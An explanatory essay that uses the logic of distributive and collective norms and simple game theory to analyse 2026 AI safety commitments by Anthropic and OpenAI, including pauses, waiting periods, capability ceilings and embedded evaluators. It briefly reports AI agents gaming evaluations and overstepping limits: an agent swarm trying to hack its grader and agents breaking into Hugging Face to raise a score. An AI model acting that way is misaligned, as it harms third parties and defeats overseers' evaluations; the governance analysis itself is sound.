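# Safety norms that each AI developer can satisfy alone and norms that only all can satisfy together

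## What is the difference between a norm each can satisfy and a norm only all can satisfy?

Safety norms for AI developers are rules about how companies should build, test and release AI systems to prevent serious harm. They apply mostly to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. A frontier developer can test its own model for dangerous abilities before release whatever its competitors decide, but it cannot hold the whole industry's capability at today's level alone. Proposals to pause training, limit the speed of progress or cap capability are harder to classify, because each developer would have to act but the intended result may depend on all of them.

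Linguists, logicians and computer scientists worked on this difference without AI companies in mind. It begins as a point about plural sentences.

### Two readings of a universal norm

"The workers each lifted a box" describes one lifting per worker, while "The workers lifted the piano" naturally describes a single lifting that they did together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plural Quantification* (2004) defines a distributive predicate as one that, by its meaning alone, holds of some things if and only if it holds of each of them. "Is on the table" is distributive, since some apples are on the table if and only if each apple is. "Form a circle" is collective, since people can form a circle although no one of them forms one. Gottlob Frege had already puzzled over a sentence of this kind, "Siemens and Halske have built the first major telegraph network", quoted in the Stanford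 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Plural Quantification*.

*Plurals* (Winter and Scha, 2014) traces the word "distributive" to arithmetic, where multiplication distributes over addition, as in (a + b) · c = (a · c) + (b · c). It also points out that many sentences have both a distributive and a collective reading. "Mary and Sue weigh 50kg" may mean that each of them weighs 50kg or that the two together do.

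"All frontier developers ought to pause" is ambiguous in much the same way. It expresses a universal norm, one that addresses every member of a group. It can mean that each developer ought to pause, or that the developers ought to work together to make all of them pause. The two readings differ in what the "ought" covers. A company can pause alone, as a person can lift a box, but bringing about a pause by everyone is more like lifting the piano.

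The joint reading does not imply that each developer ought to ensure that all pause, a claim that is almost certainly false. Lawford-Smith's *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions* (2012) illustrates why with a furniture removal company whose four members drop a piano, trapping a child. The company ought to lift the piano. If each member had the same obligation, then Kewa, one of the four, would be obliged to lift it himself. But the piano is too heavy for him, and nobody can be obliged to do what he cannot do. Any obligation Kewa has to the child must therefore be a different one, such as taking a share of the weight if the others do too.

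Computer scientists who design rules for groups of software agents face the same ambiguity, because the rules must specify who is supposed to act. Aldewereld, Dignum and Vasconcelos (2014), in *Group Norms for Multi-Agent Organisations*, sort group norms partly by who must act. Every member of a conference's programme committee must submit reviews before the deadline, but each can choose when. Lifting a table requires everyone to act at once. Talk of "each" and "all" tends to hide a third case, in which one member can satisfy the norm for the whole group. For example, if a project team must file a report after its meeting, only one member needs to file it. The paper also separates who must act from who takes the blame. A teacher may require every child to clean his or her own worktable and still cancel the whole class's break if one child does not.

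A norm is distributively satisfiable if each agent can meet its own part whatever the others do, and collectively satisfiable if only the combined conduct of several agents can meet it. A universal pause seems to fit both descriptions, since each developer can pause but the pause is universal only if all of them do. Asking three questions about the norm instead of one resolves this apparent overlap.

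### The compliance test

Suppose there are n agents, and agent i has a set of possible actions, Xᵢ. A profile lists one action for each agent, (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), so the set of all profiles is the product X₁ × X₂ × … × Xₙ. A norm is a set P of permitted profiles. Tamminga and Hindriks (2019) use nearly this set-up in *The irreducibility of collective obligations*, giving each profile the value 1 if it is ideal according to some moral code and 0 if it is not.

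A norm passes the compliance test if an observer can judge one agent's compliance without looking at what the others do. This holds if P, the set of permitted combinations of actions, is a product P = P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ, where Pᵢ is the set of actions permitted to agent i.

Suppose three developers each choose how much compute (computation for training a model) to use, in whole units from 0 to 6, and a norm sets a ceiling of 4 units on each developer's model. Each developer can satisfy this norm alone, because its permitted set is {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} whatever the others choose. The profile (3, 3, 4) complies. The profile (5, 3, 4) does not, because the first developer used 5 units. An inspector could detect that breach from the first developer's records alone.

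If a shared budget replaces the ceiling, the three developers together may use at most 10 units. Again (3, 3, 4) complies and (5, 3, 4), which totals 12, is a breach, but (5, 3, 2) complies. The first developer may therefore use 5 units if the third uses 2 but not if the third uses 4, so an inspector who sees only the first developer's records can no longer tell whether its 5 units are allowed. If the budget were a product, 5 would be in the first developer's permitted set because (5, 3, 2) complies, and 3 and 4 would be in the other two developers' permitted sets because (3, 3, 4) complies. Then (5, 3, 4) would also be permitted, but it exceeds the budget, so the budget is not a product.

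A ceiling on "the frontier as a whole", unlike the budget, is a norm that each developer can satisfy alone. The frontier is the level of the most capable model, so it stays below the ceiling exactly when every model does. This makes a ceiling on the frontier the same norm as a ceiling on each developer. Developers cannot each satisfy a limit on a total alone, nor a limit relative to rivals, such as "train nothing more capable than the best model of any competitor".

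Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak (2014), in *Playing with Norms*, draw the same distinction in the theory of multi-agent systems. They call a norm "simple" if the actions it forbids to an agent never depend on what the others do, and they criticize earlier work for considering only simple norms. Their example of a norm that is not simple involves a jazz trio. The norm forbids each musician to play unless the other two are playing, and if the others have taken the double bass and the drums, it requires Keith to take the piano. It permits all three to play or all three to stay silent, but it forbids Keith to play the piano alone.

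For norms that are not simple and forbid whole combinations of actions, Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak adopt a minimal definition of compliance, under which one or more agents comply if the others could still act so that the complete profile is permitted. This definition is very weak in the budget example. If the three developers use 5, 3 and 4 units, they exceed the limit of 10 by 2, yet each of them complies. The developer that uses 5 complies because the others could have used 3 and 2, and the other two comply because they also left the rest a way to stay within the limit.

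A group can fix this by dividing the budget in advance. If the developers agree on quotas of 3, 3 and 4 units, the norm becomes a product and passes the compliance test, and the total stays within budget as long as everyone keeps to their quota. The drawbacks are that the quotas forbid some allocations that fit the budget, such as (5, 3, 2), and that someone has to decide who gets the 4 units.

In a universal pause, each developer can satisfy its part of the norm alone. Its permitted set contains one action, "pause", and the permitted profiles are the product of all the developers' sets. Whether a particular company has complied therefore depends only on what that company does.

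### The power test

The power test identifies which agents or groups can ensure that the whole norm is met. A group G passes if its members have a combination of actions that keeps the profile inside P whatever the agents outside G do. This follows Tamminga and Hindriks, for whom a group "sees to it" that something is true when the group's part of the profile is enough to make it true, whatever non-members choose.

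Schwenkenbecher's *The Possibility of Collective Moral Obligations* gives an example with the same structure as a universal pause. Two neighbours live on opposite shores of a protected lake, and the local council instructs both to let no sewage or grey water into it. Each can keep their own waste out. Neither can guarantee alone that the lake stays clean, because the other might not comply, but the two together can. Likewise, only all developers together can guarantee a universal pause, because any developer outside a smaller group could continue.

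The illustration shows that the two tests are distinct. Whether a norm concerns each agent's own conduct or a total does not determine how easy it is to guarantee.

| Norm for three developers | Compliance test | Smallest group that passes the power test |
|---|---|---|
| Each uses at most 4 units | Passes | All three |
| Together they use at most 10 units | Fails | Any two |
| All pause | Passes | All three |
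| At least one publishes a joint incident report | Fails | Any one |

The budget fails the compliance test, but two developers can guarantee it without the third. If they use no more than 4 units between them, the third can add at most 6, so the total stays at 10 or below. As with the meeting report in Aldewereld and colleagues' example, no particular developer has to write the incident report, and any of them can satisfy the norm alone by writing it. All three developers are needed to guarantee the ceiling, even though it is very easy to check.

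The power test matters for what anyone can be obliged to do. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) distinguishes two of the several versions of the principle that "ought implies can". On the weaker version, if an agent ought to bring something about, that thing must be possible. On the stronger version, the agent must be able to bring it about. A pause by every developer is possible, but no single developer can bring it about. The claim that one developer ought to bring about a universal pause is therefore consistent with the weaker version but not the stronger one, and the same is true of Kewa's supposed duty to lift the piano.

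Tamminga and Hindriks' logic supports the same conclusion and shows why it holds. In their system, an agent or group ought to see to it that something happens if every one of its best available actions ensures it. They rank actions by dominance, so one action is at least as good as another if it does at least as well whatever the non-members do. Suppose the only ideal combination of actions is the one in which all three developers pause. Pausing is then better than continuing for each developer, because it does better if the others pause and no worse if they do not. Hence each developer ought to pause, and the three together ought to see to it that all pause, so both readings of the universal norm are true here. But no single developer ought to see to it that all pause, since its own pause does not ensure that.

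This result depends on the ranking, however, because the argument that each developer ought to pause would fail if a pause by one alone did more harm than no pause at all. Philosophers also disagree about what kind of thing a group's obligation is. In *Collective Obligations*, Wringe distinguishes obligations that a group bears from those that individuals bear as its members, and in *So What's My Part?*, Schulz (2023) warns that moving between the two levels easily causes confusion.

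### The purpose test

Unlike the first two tests, the purpose test depends on what the norm is for. It measures how much of the norm's intended benefit one agent's compliance produces if the others do not comply. The neighbour who keeps her sewage out of the lake has complied with the council's rule, but halving the sewage could leave the lake half as dirty or just as lifeless as before, depending on its ecology.

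*Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2009) studies a strict form of this question by separating a norm from its objective and asking which groups have to comply for the objective to be met. In its example, four people at a conference share one printer, two scanners and three PCs, and take turns to pick up or release equipment. Person a needs the printer and a PC, b needs the printer and a scanner, c needs a scanner and a PC, and d needs only a scanner. Under the norm, anyone who has all the equipment they need must release it all on their next turn. The objective is for each person to have, again and again, everything they need at once.

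If a ignores the norm, he can keep the printer forever and b never prints. If b ignores it, a never prints. So both must comply, but that is not enough, because c and d could each keep a scanner and leave b without one. If either c or d also complies, the objective is met. Ågotnes and colleagues define the resilience of a norm as the largest number of defectors it can tolerate, whoever they are. Here it is zero, because a single defection by a or b defeats the objective.

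Then they change the circumstances and keep the rule. If a goes home, it is enough for any two of the remaining three to comply, so the norm tolerates one defector. If all four stay but each needs only a PC, it is enough for any two of the four to comply, so the norm tolerates two. In every version, each person must release what they hold once they have all they need. How many defectors the norm tolerates depends on the number of machines and who wants them, which can't be worked out from the wording of the rule.

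Some outcomes need several contributors. Schwenkenbecher calls this necessity "strict" if everyone available has to contribute and "wide" if there are more potential contributors than the outcome requires. Ten passers-by who free a motorcyclist from under a car may be more than the rescue requires. Herd immunity does not need everyone, since for some diseases it requires about 90 percent of people to be immune. A universal pause strictly requires every developer by definition, but for lowering risk, presumably the purpose of a pause, the necessity may be strict, wide or neither.

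Suppose, for illustration, that a pause by all three developers would reduce risk by 90 units. If each large training run adds a separate danger, one developer's pause might reduce risk by 30 units whatever the others do. If the danger comes from the first system to reach some level of capability, and the other two developers would reach it on the same date anyway, one pause does not reduce risk at all. If the rivals hire the pausing company's engineers and speed up, the pause could increase risk. The norm is the same in all three cases. It passes the compliance test, and only all three developers together can guarantee it. Deciding which case applies requires evidence about how AI risk arises and how rivals respond.

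### What each developer stands to gain

The three tests don't account for what the developers want. Game theory represents this by giving each agent a payoff for every profile. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the payoff of the agent whose actions label the rows, and the second is the other agent's payoff. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

A dominant strategy is the best action for an agent whatever the others do. Suppose two developers use the same software library, and each can repair a flaw in its own systems at a small cost. A repair is worth 2 to the developer that makes it and 1 to the other, whose systems connect to the repaired ones.

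| | Repair | Leave |
|---|---|---|
| **Repair** | 3, 3 | 2, 1 |
| **Leave** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

If the other developer repairs, a developer gets 3 by repairing and 1 by leaving the flaw. If the other does not, it gets 2 by repairing and 0 by leaving the flaw. Repairing is dominant for both, so neither has to guess what the other will do.

Often no action is dominant, and an agent's best choice depends on what the others choose. In the standard definitions, given by Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak, a best response is an action that does at least as well as any alternative, given what the others are doing. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions, one for each agent, in which every action is a best response, so no one can do better by changing only their own action. Tamminga and Hindriks give an example in which Angela and Bob can save a drowning person if both swim out or if both take the motorized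 dinghy. If one swims and the other takes the dinghy, the person drowns. A rescue counts as 1 for each of them.

| | Swim | Boat |
|---|---|---|
| **Swim** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Boat** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In one Nash equilibrium Angela and Bob both swim, and in the other they both take the boat. They want the same thing, but they can still fail without a shared plan. The norm "save the person" fails the compliance test here because we can't tell whether Angela should swim without knowing what Bob is doing.

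The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects. Each does better by testifying against the other, whatever the other does, and both end up with longer sentences than if both had kept silent. The same structure with two developers looks like this:

| | Pause | Continue |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Continue** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If its rival pauses, a developer gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing, perhaps because the rival's customers switch to it. If its rival continues, the developer gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Continuing is therefore the dominant strategy, and the only Nash equilibrium is for both to continue, which gives each a payoff of 1 when both could have had 3 by pausing. Better information does not help, because a developer that knew its rival would pause would still do better by continuing.

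In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases hares goes home with nothing. With developers in place of hunters:

| | Pause | Continue |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Continue** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each developer's best response is now to do what its rival does, whether that is pausing or continuing. Both pausing and both continuing are Nash equilibria, and both developers prefer the one in which they pause. The norm "both pause" has the same permitted profile as in the prisoner's dilemma, and the results of the first two tests are the same. But the only obstacle is now doubt that the rival will pause, because a developer in the stag hunt wants to pause if its rival does.

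How sure a developer must be that its rival will pause depends on the payoffs. If p is the probability that the rival pauses, pausing brings 4p on average and continuing brings 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Pausing is better only if p is above two thirds. If a lone pause is worth 1 instead of 0, say, because it lowers the risk a little even when the rival continues, then pausing brings 3p + 1 on average and is better if p is above one half.

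## Which AI safety norms can one developer satisfy alone?

In 2026, frontier developers adopted or proposed safety norms that ranged from reporting on their own models to slowing down the whole industry. Most came from Anthropic and OpenAI. The table applies the three tests to seven of these norms, treating each as a norm for all frontier developers.

| Norm | Compliance test | Who can guarantee it (power test) | Benefit if only one developer complies (purpose test) |
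|---|---|---|---|
| Publish regular risk reports | Passes | All developers | Most of the benefit for that developer's models |
| Admit embedded outside evaluators | Passes | All developers, with willing evaluators | Most of the benefit for that developer's conduct |
| Wait before using a new model to build the next | Passes, unless "new" means ahead of rivals | All developers | Depends on how close rivals are |
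| Delay a training run | Passes | All developers | Safer training of that model, little effect on rivals |
| Stay below a capability ceiling | Passes, given a common measure | All developers able to exceed it | Little, if a rival exceeds it |
| Keep the frontier within a speed limit | Passes only with a fixed schedule | All developers able to exceed it | Little, if a rival exceeds it |
| Pause completely | Passes | All developers | Disputed |

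The power test gives much the same result for every norm, because one holdout can defeat a universal norm on risk reports as well as a universal pause. The compliance test also fails to separate the norms cleanly, because an observer can judge most of them one company at a time. The norms differ most in the last column, whose entries are judgements rather than measurements. A risk report informs the public about one company's models even if no other company writes one. A pause is meant to stop anyone from building dangerous systems too soon, but one company's pause leaves the others free to build them.

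### Anthropic's two lists

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. In the first version, from September 2023, the company promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The October 2024 version required stricter protection against theft and misuse for models that reached certain capability thresholds (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic could keep such promises whatever its rivals did, in the worst case by stopping. An observer needed to know only about Anthropic's own models and safeguards to judge whether it had kept them.

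Anthropic ended the unconditional promise on February 24, 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect. It gave a "collective action problem" as its reason. Society is concerned with the overall level of catastrophic risk, it argued, and that depends on several developers. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others went ahead without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

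The new version therefore contains two lists. One covers what Anthropic expects to achieve regardless of what other companies do, and the other covers what it recommends the whole industry do to keep catastrophic risk low. For AI systems that could automate the work of large research teams, Anthropic's own list includes ambitious security research and comprehensive logs of all critical AI development. Under the industry list, which is much more demanding, every frontier developer should make a strong argument that even users backed by a leading state will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm through its models.

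Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The obstacle differs between recommendations. Most concern a developer's own systems, and these pass the compliance test because a developer with no strong argument for a model's safety could still comply by not building it. For these recommendations, the obstacles are what a developer would lose by complying and doubt about the benefit while rivals continue.

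Some of the difficulty of meeting safety norms doesn't come from rivals. Anthropic expects to continuously meet the industry standard for protecting against basic chemical and biological weapons, but it doesn't guarantee this because attackers keep adapting, and would do so even if every other developer complied.

One recommendation does depend on what other developers do. Anthropic thinks developers of highly automated research systems should protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, against the strongest plausible attackers that are not part of a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers inside such a regime would not need to treat each other as threats. Suppose a company's defences would stop every attacker except one very capable rival. Those defences are adequate only if that rival has joined the regime. An inspector therefore cannot judge them from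 the company's own records, so the recommendation fails the compliance test.

Anthropic defends the division partly by pointing out that it still uses the industry list to guide its planning and policy work, and that it hopes to spread the recommendations by example, research and advocacy. A separate appendix contains commitments that depend on competitors' conduct. After readers questioned the wording, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause in any circumstances it thought appropriate. Three revisions later, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, keeps both lists and the reason for separating them, and says the company would "strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix does not cover.

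But the freedom to pause is only a permission, so a developer cannot breach it by going ahead. Under the old promise, observers could have accused Anthropic of breaking its word if it went ahead without the required safeguards, but under the new policy, outside the cases in the appendix, the same conduct need not violate anything. Anthropic also states that the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its plans for security and other safety work, are not hard commitments. Critics make a similar complaint about promises that depend on rivals. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches commentary on Anthropic's stock market listing, describes an earlier pledge to slow down only if every competitor did the same as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will."

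The policy makes it harder for Anthropic to quietly use its rivals as an excuse. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because other companies' systems already make the risk high, it must publish a comparison with competitors and explain how that comparison affected its decision. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, must explicitly approve the report. Anthropic can meet these requirements alone, even though they concern what others are doing. The three tests don't settle the moral question of whether rivals' conduct can justify dropping the original promise.

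### Risk reports and embedded evaluators

Version 3.4 requires a risk report every three to six months. The report must cover Anthropic's publicly deployed models and any models in internal use that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. For each threat, the company must describe the evidence, its safeguards and the remaining risk. It must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. For example, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that unknown, severe misalignment (a model's pursuit of goals its developers did not intend) is very unlikely.

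A reader can check whether such a report appeared on time and covered the required topics without knowing what OpenAI did. It is harder to check whether the analysis is right. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate. The policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers models that cross the threshold for automated research and omits information a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases. Anthropic can therefore satisfy the norm alone and can largely judge its own performance.

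The Roadmap similarly includes a goal that Anthropic could meet regardless of what its rivals did. In February 2026, the company set out to build a method for finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) that would match all the participants in its bug bounty combined. The bounty pays outsiders for finding flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company tested an automated system against the results of bounties it had run between April 20 and September 11. It declared the goal complete on October 6, almost three months before the target date.

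Embedded evaluators would give outsiders a closer view. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed them in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had become convinced that AI's growing role in building its successors was drastically speeding up progress. He was also worried by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He argued for pacing, which he distinguished from halting training. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

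Amodei divided his plan into steps according to who has to act. A single company can take the first step alone by giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally. The second step requires frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei thought some of this coordination would face legal obstacles and need government support. In the third step, the United States and other democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The steps don't have to happen strictly in order.

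Even the first step, embedding outside evaluators, requires a willing evaluator, but it does not require a rival's cooperation. Anthropic soon found an evaluator in METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Tech Trenches gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR attributed around 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. Only one developer had to cooperate for the public to learn this, but the public did not learn whether the same was true at OpenAI, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

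Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that evaluators of this kind would stay independent. Amodei compares them with the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit those supervisors because governments require it. He argues that an evaluator with a desk at Anthropic will either earn a salary like an Anthropic engineer's, paid by people with money in the company, or earn far less and eventually apply for a job there. He expects the relationship to be closer to the one between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. His objection is about how well the norm works, and it would apply equally if every developer admitted evaluators on the same terms. A legal requirement would partly answer it, and Amodei wants governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitment.

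### Waiting periods and delayed training

On November 30 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines five principles for legislation, covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. He also described steps Anthropic had already taken alone.

The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. AI companies have long used models for parts of this work, such as writing code to filter data. Amodei wants to prevent the extreme case, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. His proposed law would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve later ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

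Anthropic adopted a much shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", the company will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, but can still use it for safety and security research. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei said the company might increase the number of days over time.

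Anthropic can wait 14 days whatever OpenAI does, but whether the rule requires it to wait depends on what "the frontier" means. If it means the best model anywhere, a rival's release can change whether Anthropic has to wait. Suppose Anthropic finishes a model that scores 105 on some capability index when the best existing model scores 100. An engineer who uses the new model for capability research on the third day breaks the rule. If a rival had released a model scoring 110 the week before, the same engineer would have broken no rule. An inspector would have to know about the rival's model to tell the difference, so the rule fails the compliance test under this definition. If the frontier means Anthropic's own best model, the rule passes. Anthropic could also comply under either definition by waiting 14 days after every new model.

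Critics object more to the length of the wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI beyond Anthropic's control. He calculates that the rule would then gain 6 × 14 = 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reach a lower figure using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126. The gain is small because researchers can keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. These figures depend on the assumptions of a single model of AI progress, but the same effect is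 plausible under any rule that restricts only the newest system. The delays are also well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped pacing could provide.

Häggström also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay that outcome. Anthropic could satisfy the 60-day wait alone, just as it satisfies the 14-day rule, though the longer wait would be a greater burden.

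The other step was to delay pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for Anthropic's next model. The company moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and Amodei said it would wait longer if its progress on safety and security was not good enough by then. He said no safety incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic used the time to strengthen the protection of its model weights and improve alignment, the fit between an AI system's behaviour and what its developers intend. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

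Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he acknowledged Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay, which would make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, though it had released two updated models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9. It had held back its Mythos model from February to June that year, and Amodei thought it had probably lost a large part of a lead of several months as a result.

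OpenAI has also paused some of its own work. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI also paused 25 percent of its production engineering projects during a security sprint and moved the engineers to securing its systems. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work. OpenAI said in its November 30 statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, that this pause came "at a real competitive cost".

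These cases are direct evidence that a leading developer can pause or delay its own work while rivals continue. They do not show how much the pauses reduced risk. The companies also chose how long the pauses lasted and the conditions for ending them.

They also show a limit of the compliance test. An observer can judge whether Anthropic delayed a training run without looking at OpenAI, but still has to look inside Anthropic. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. The company alone decides when its security is good enough to start. The 14-day rule has the same limit, because it depends on distinguishing capability research from safety research, and Anthropic draws that line itself.

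Outsiders have one reason to believe the delay happened. Anthropic had already disclosed in its October 26 prospectus that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month, and a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Tech Trenches accepts for this reason that something changed. But a prospectus reveals very little about what happened inside the company day to day.

Amodei had already answered this objection in his September essay, which calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any pacing commitment. Evaluators with employee-like access could see when Anthropic finished training a model and which research jobs used it during the next 14 days. They could also read what those jobs were for and judge whether "safety research" described them fairly. The comprehensive development logs on Anthropic's list would make this much easier. The objection is correct about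 what the public can see now, but it does not show that a self-imposed delay is impossible to verify.

Access alone would not be enough. An evaluator would also need to be assigned to check the rule and allowed to report breaches. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei does not say that anyone checks the 14 days or publishes a record of them. Karpf quotes a critic who thinks Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A company that invited an evaluator in could still dismiss it when its findings mattered most.

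### Ceilings, speed limits and pauses

OpenAI's statement of November 30, which Altman signed with the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposes two principles for the whole industry. The first would set evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people's own abilities grow. The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they go beyond each capability threshold.

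A limit relative to people, unlike one relative to rivals, does not move when another company releases a new model, so each developer can stay below it alone. The second principle also passes the compliance test, because a developer can either stop at the threshold or demonstrate its safeguards. Amodei's fifth principle is similar in form, since he would let an agency set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of models that reach them without matching improvements in safety and security.

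The developers do need to agree on how to measure capability. OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other evaluations and has decided to publish its own figures over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a passage consists of N tokens, the pieces into which a model divides text, and the model gives them probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

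A lower number means better prediction, so a ceiling on capability would be a floor on perplexity.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, UA.News reports. One possible reason is that they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models each give a passage a probability of 1/4,096. The first model divides it into six tokens and has a perplexity of 4, because 4⁶ = 4,096. The second divides it into four tokens and has a perplexity of 8, because 8⁴ = 4,096. If the rule forbids any perplexity below 5, the first company breaks it and the second does not, although their models predict the passage equally well. Each company can comply alone using its own method, but the same minimum perplexity then sets different limits on how well their models may predict text. Companies would have to set a common limit together,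 although each could comply with it alone.

OpenAI adds that it increasingly makes serious safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. It wants shared standards so that caution does not put a developer at a disadvantage. This gives OpenAI a reason to want others to comply, but it could still observe a ceiling by itself. The company also says that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, a commitment it could also keep alone. But Tech Trenches points out that the statement contains no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body, so it would currently be hard to say what counts as a breach.

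Speed limits raise a different problem. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), the company had already suggested a collective agreement to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year. Let Fₜ be the score of the best model at the end of year t, and suppose the norm allows the frontier to rise by at most 10 points a year:

Fₜ₊₁ ≤ Fₜ + 10.

Three developers begin with models that score 100, 95 and 80. In the first year, each must keep its score at or below 110, and can do so whatever the others do. The limit does not hold the third developer back much, since it may gain 30 points.

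The second year's limit depends on how far the best model got in the first year. If it reached 110, the new limit is 120, but if it reached only 104, the new limit is 114. A developer that reaches 118 in the second year therefore complies in the first case but breaks the rule in the other. It cannot tell from its own records which case applies, because another company may have set the previous year's frontier. Over several years, then, a speed limit on the frontier fails the compliance test, although a ceiling passes it.

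The developers could fix this by agreeing on a schedule of 110, 120 and 130 points for the first three years. The speed limit would become a ceiling that rises on known dates, and an inspector could judge each company separately. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, defines pacing similarly, as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear within a given jurisdiction. Alternatively, each developer could limit its own gains to 10 points a year. This also passes the compliance test and keeps the frontier within the limit, but the developer that began at 80 could reach only 90 in the first year and could never catch up with leaders that used their full allowance.

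A fixed schedule makes compliance easy to judge, but one developer still cannot guarantee that every frontier developer follows it. A government could change the result of the power test, because an agency with the authority and means to block training runs could keep even unwilling companies in its jurisdiction within the limit. It could not restrain companies elsewhere, which is why Amodei's September plan has a third step. UA.News notes that Amodei looks to Congress for enforcement, while OpenAI's statement does not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

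In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first, that AI offers great benefits, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. "Infeasible" makes sense for a pause by every developer, which no single company can bring about, but one company can pause its own work, and the promise to stop would be empty if it could not. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

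In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, made a more modest request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately, but did not ask any company to pause. They wanted industry, government and society to have the option of buying time, and they thought the world lacked the tools to do so across the whole frontier.

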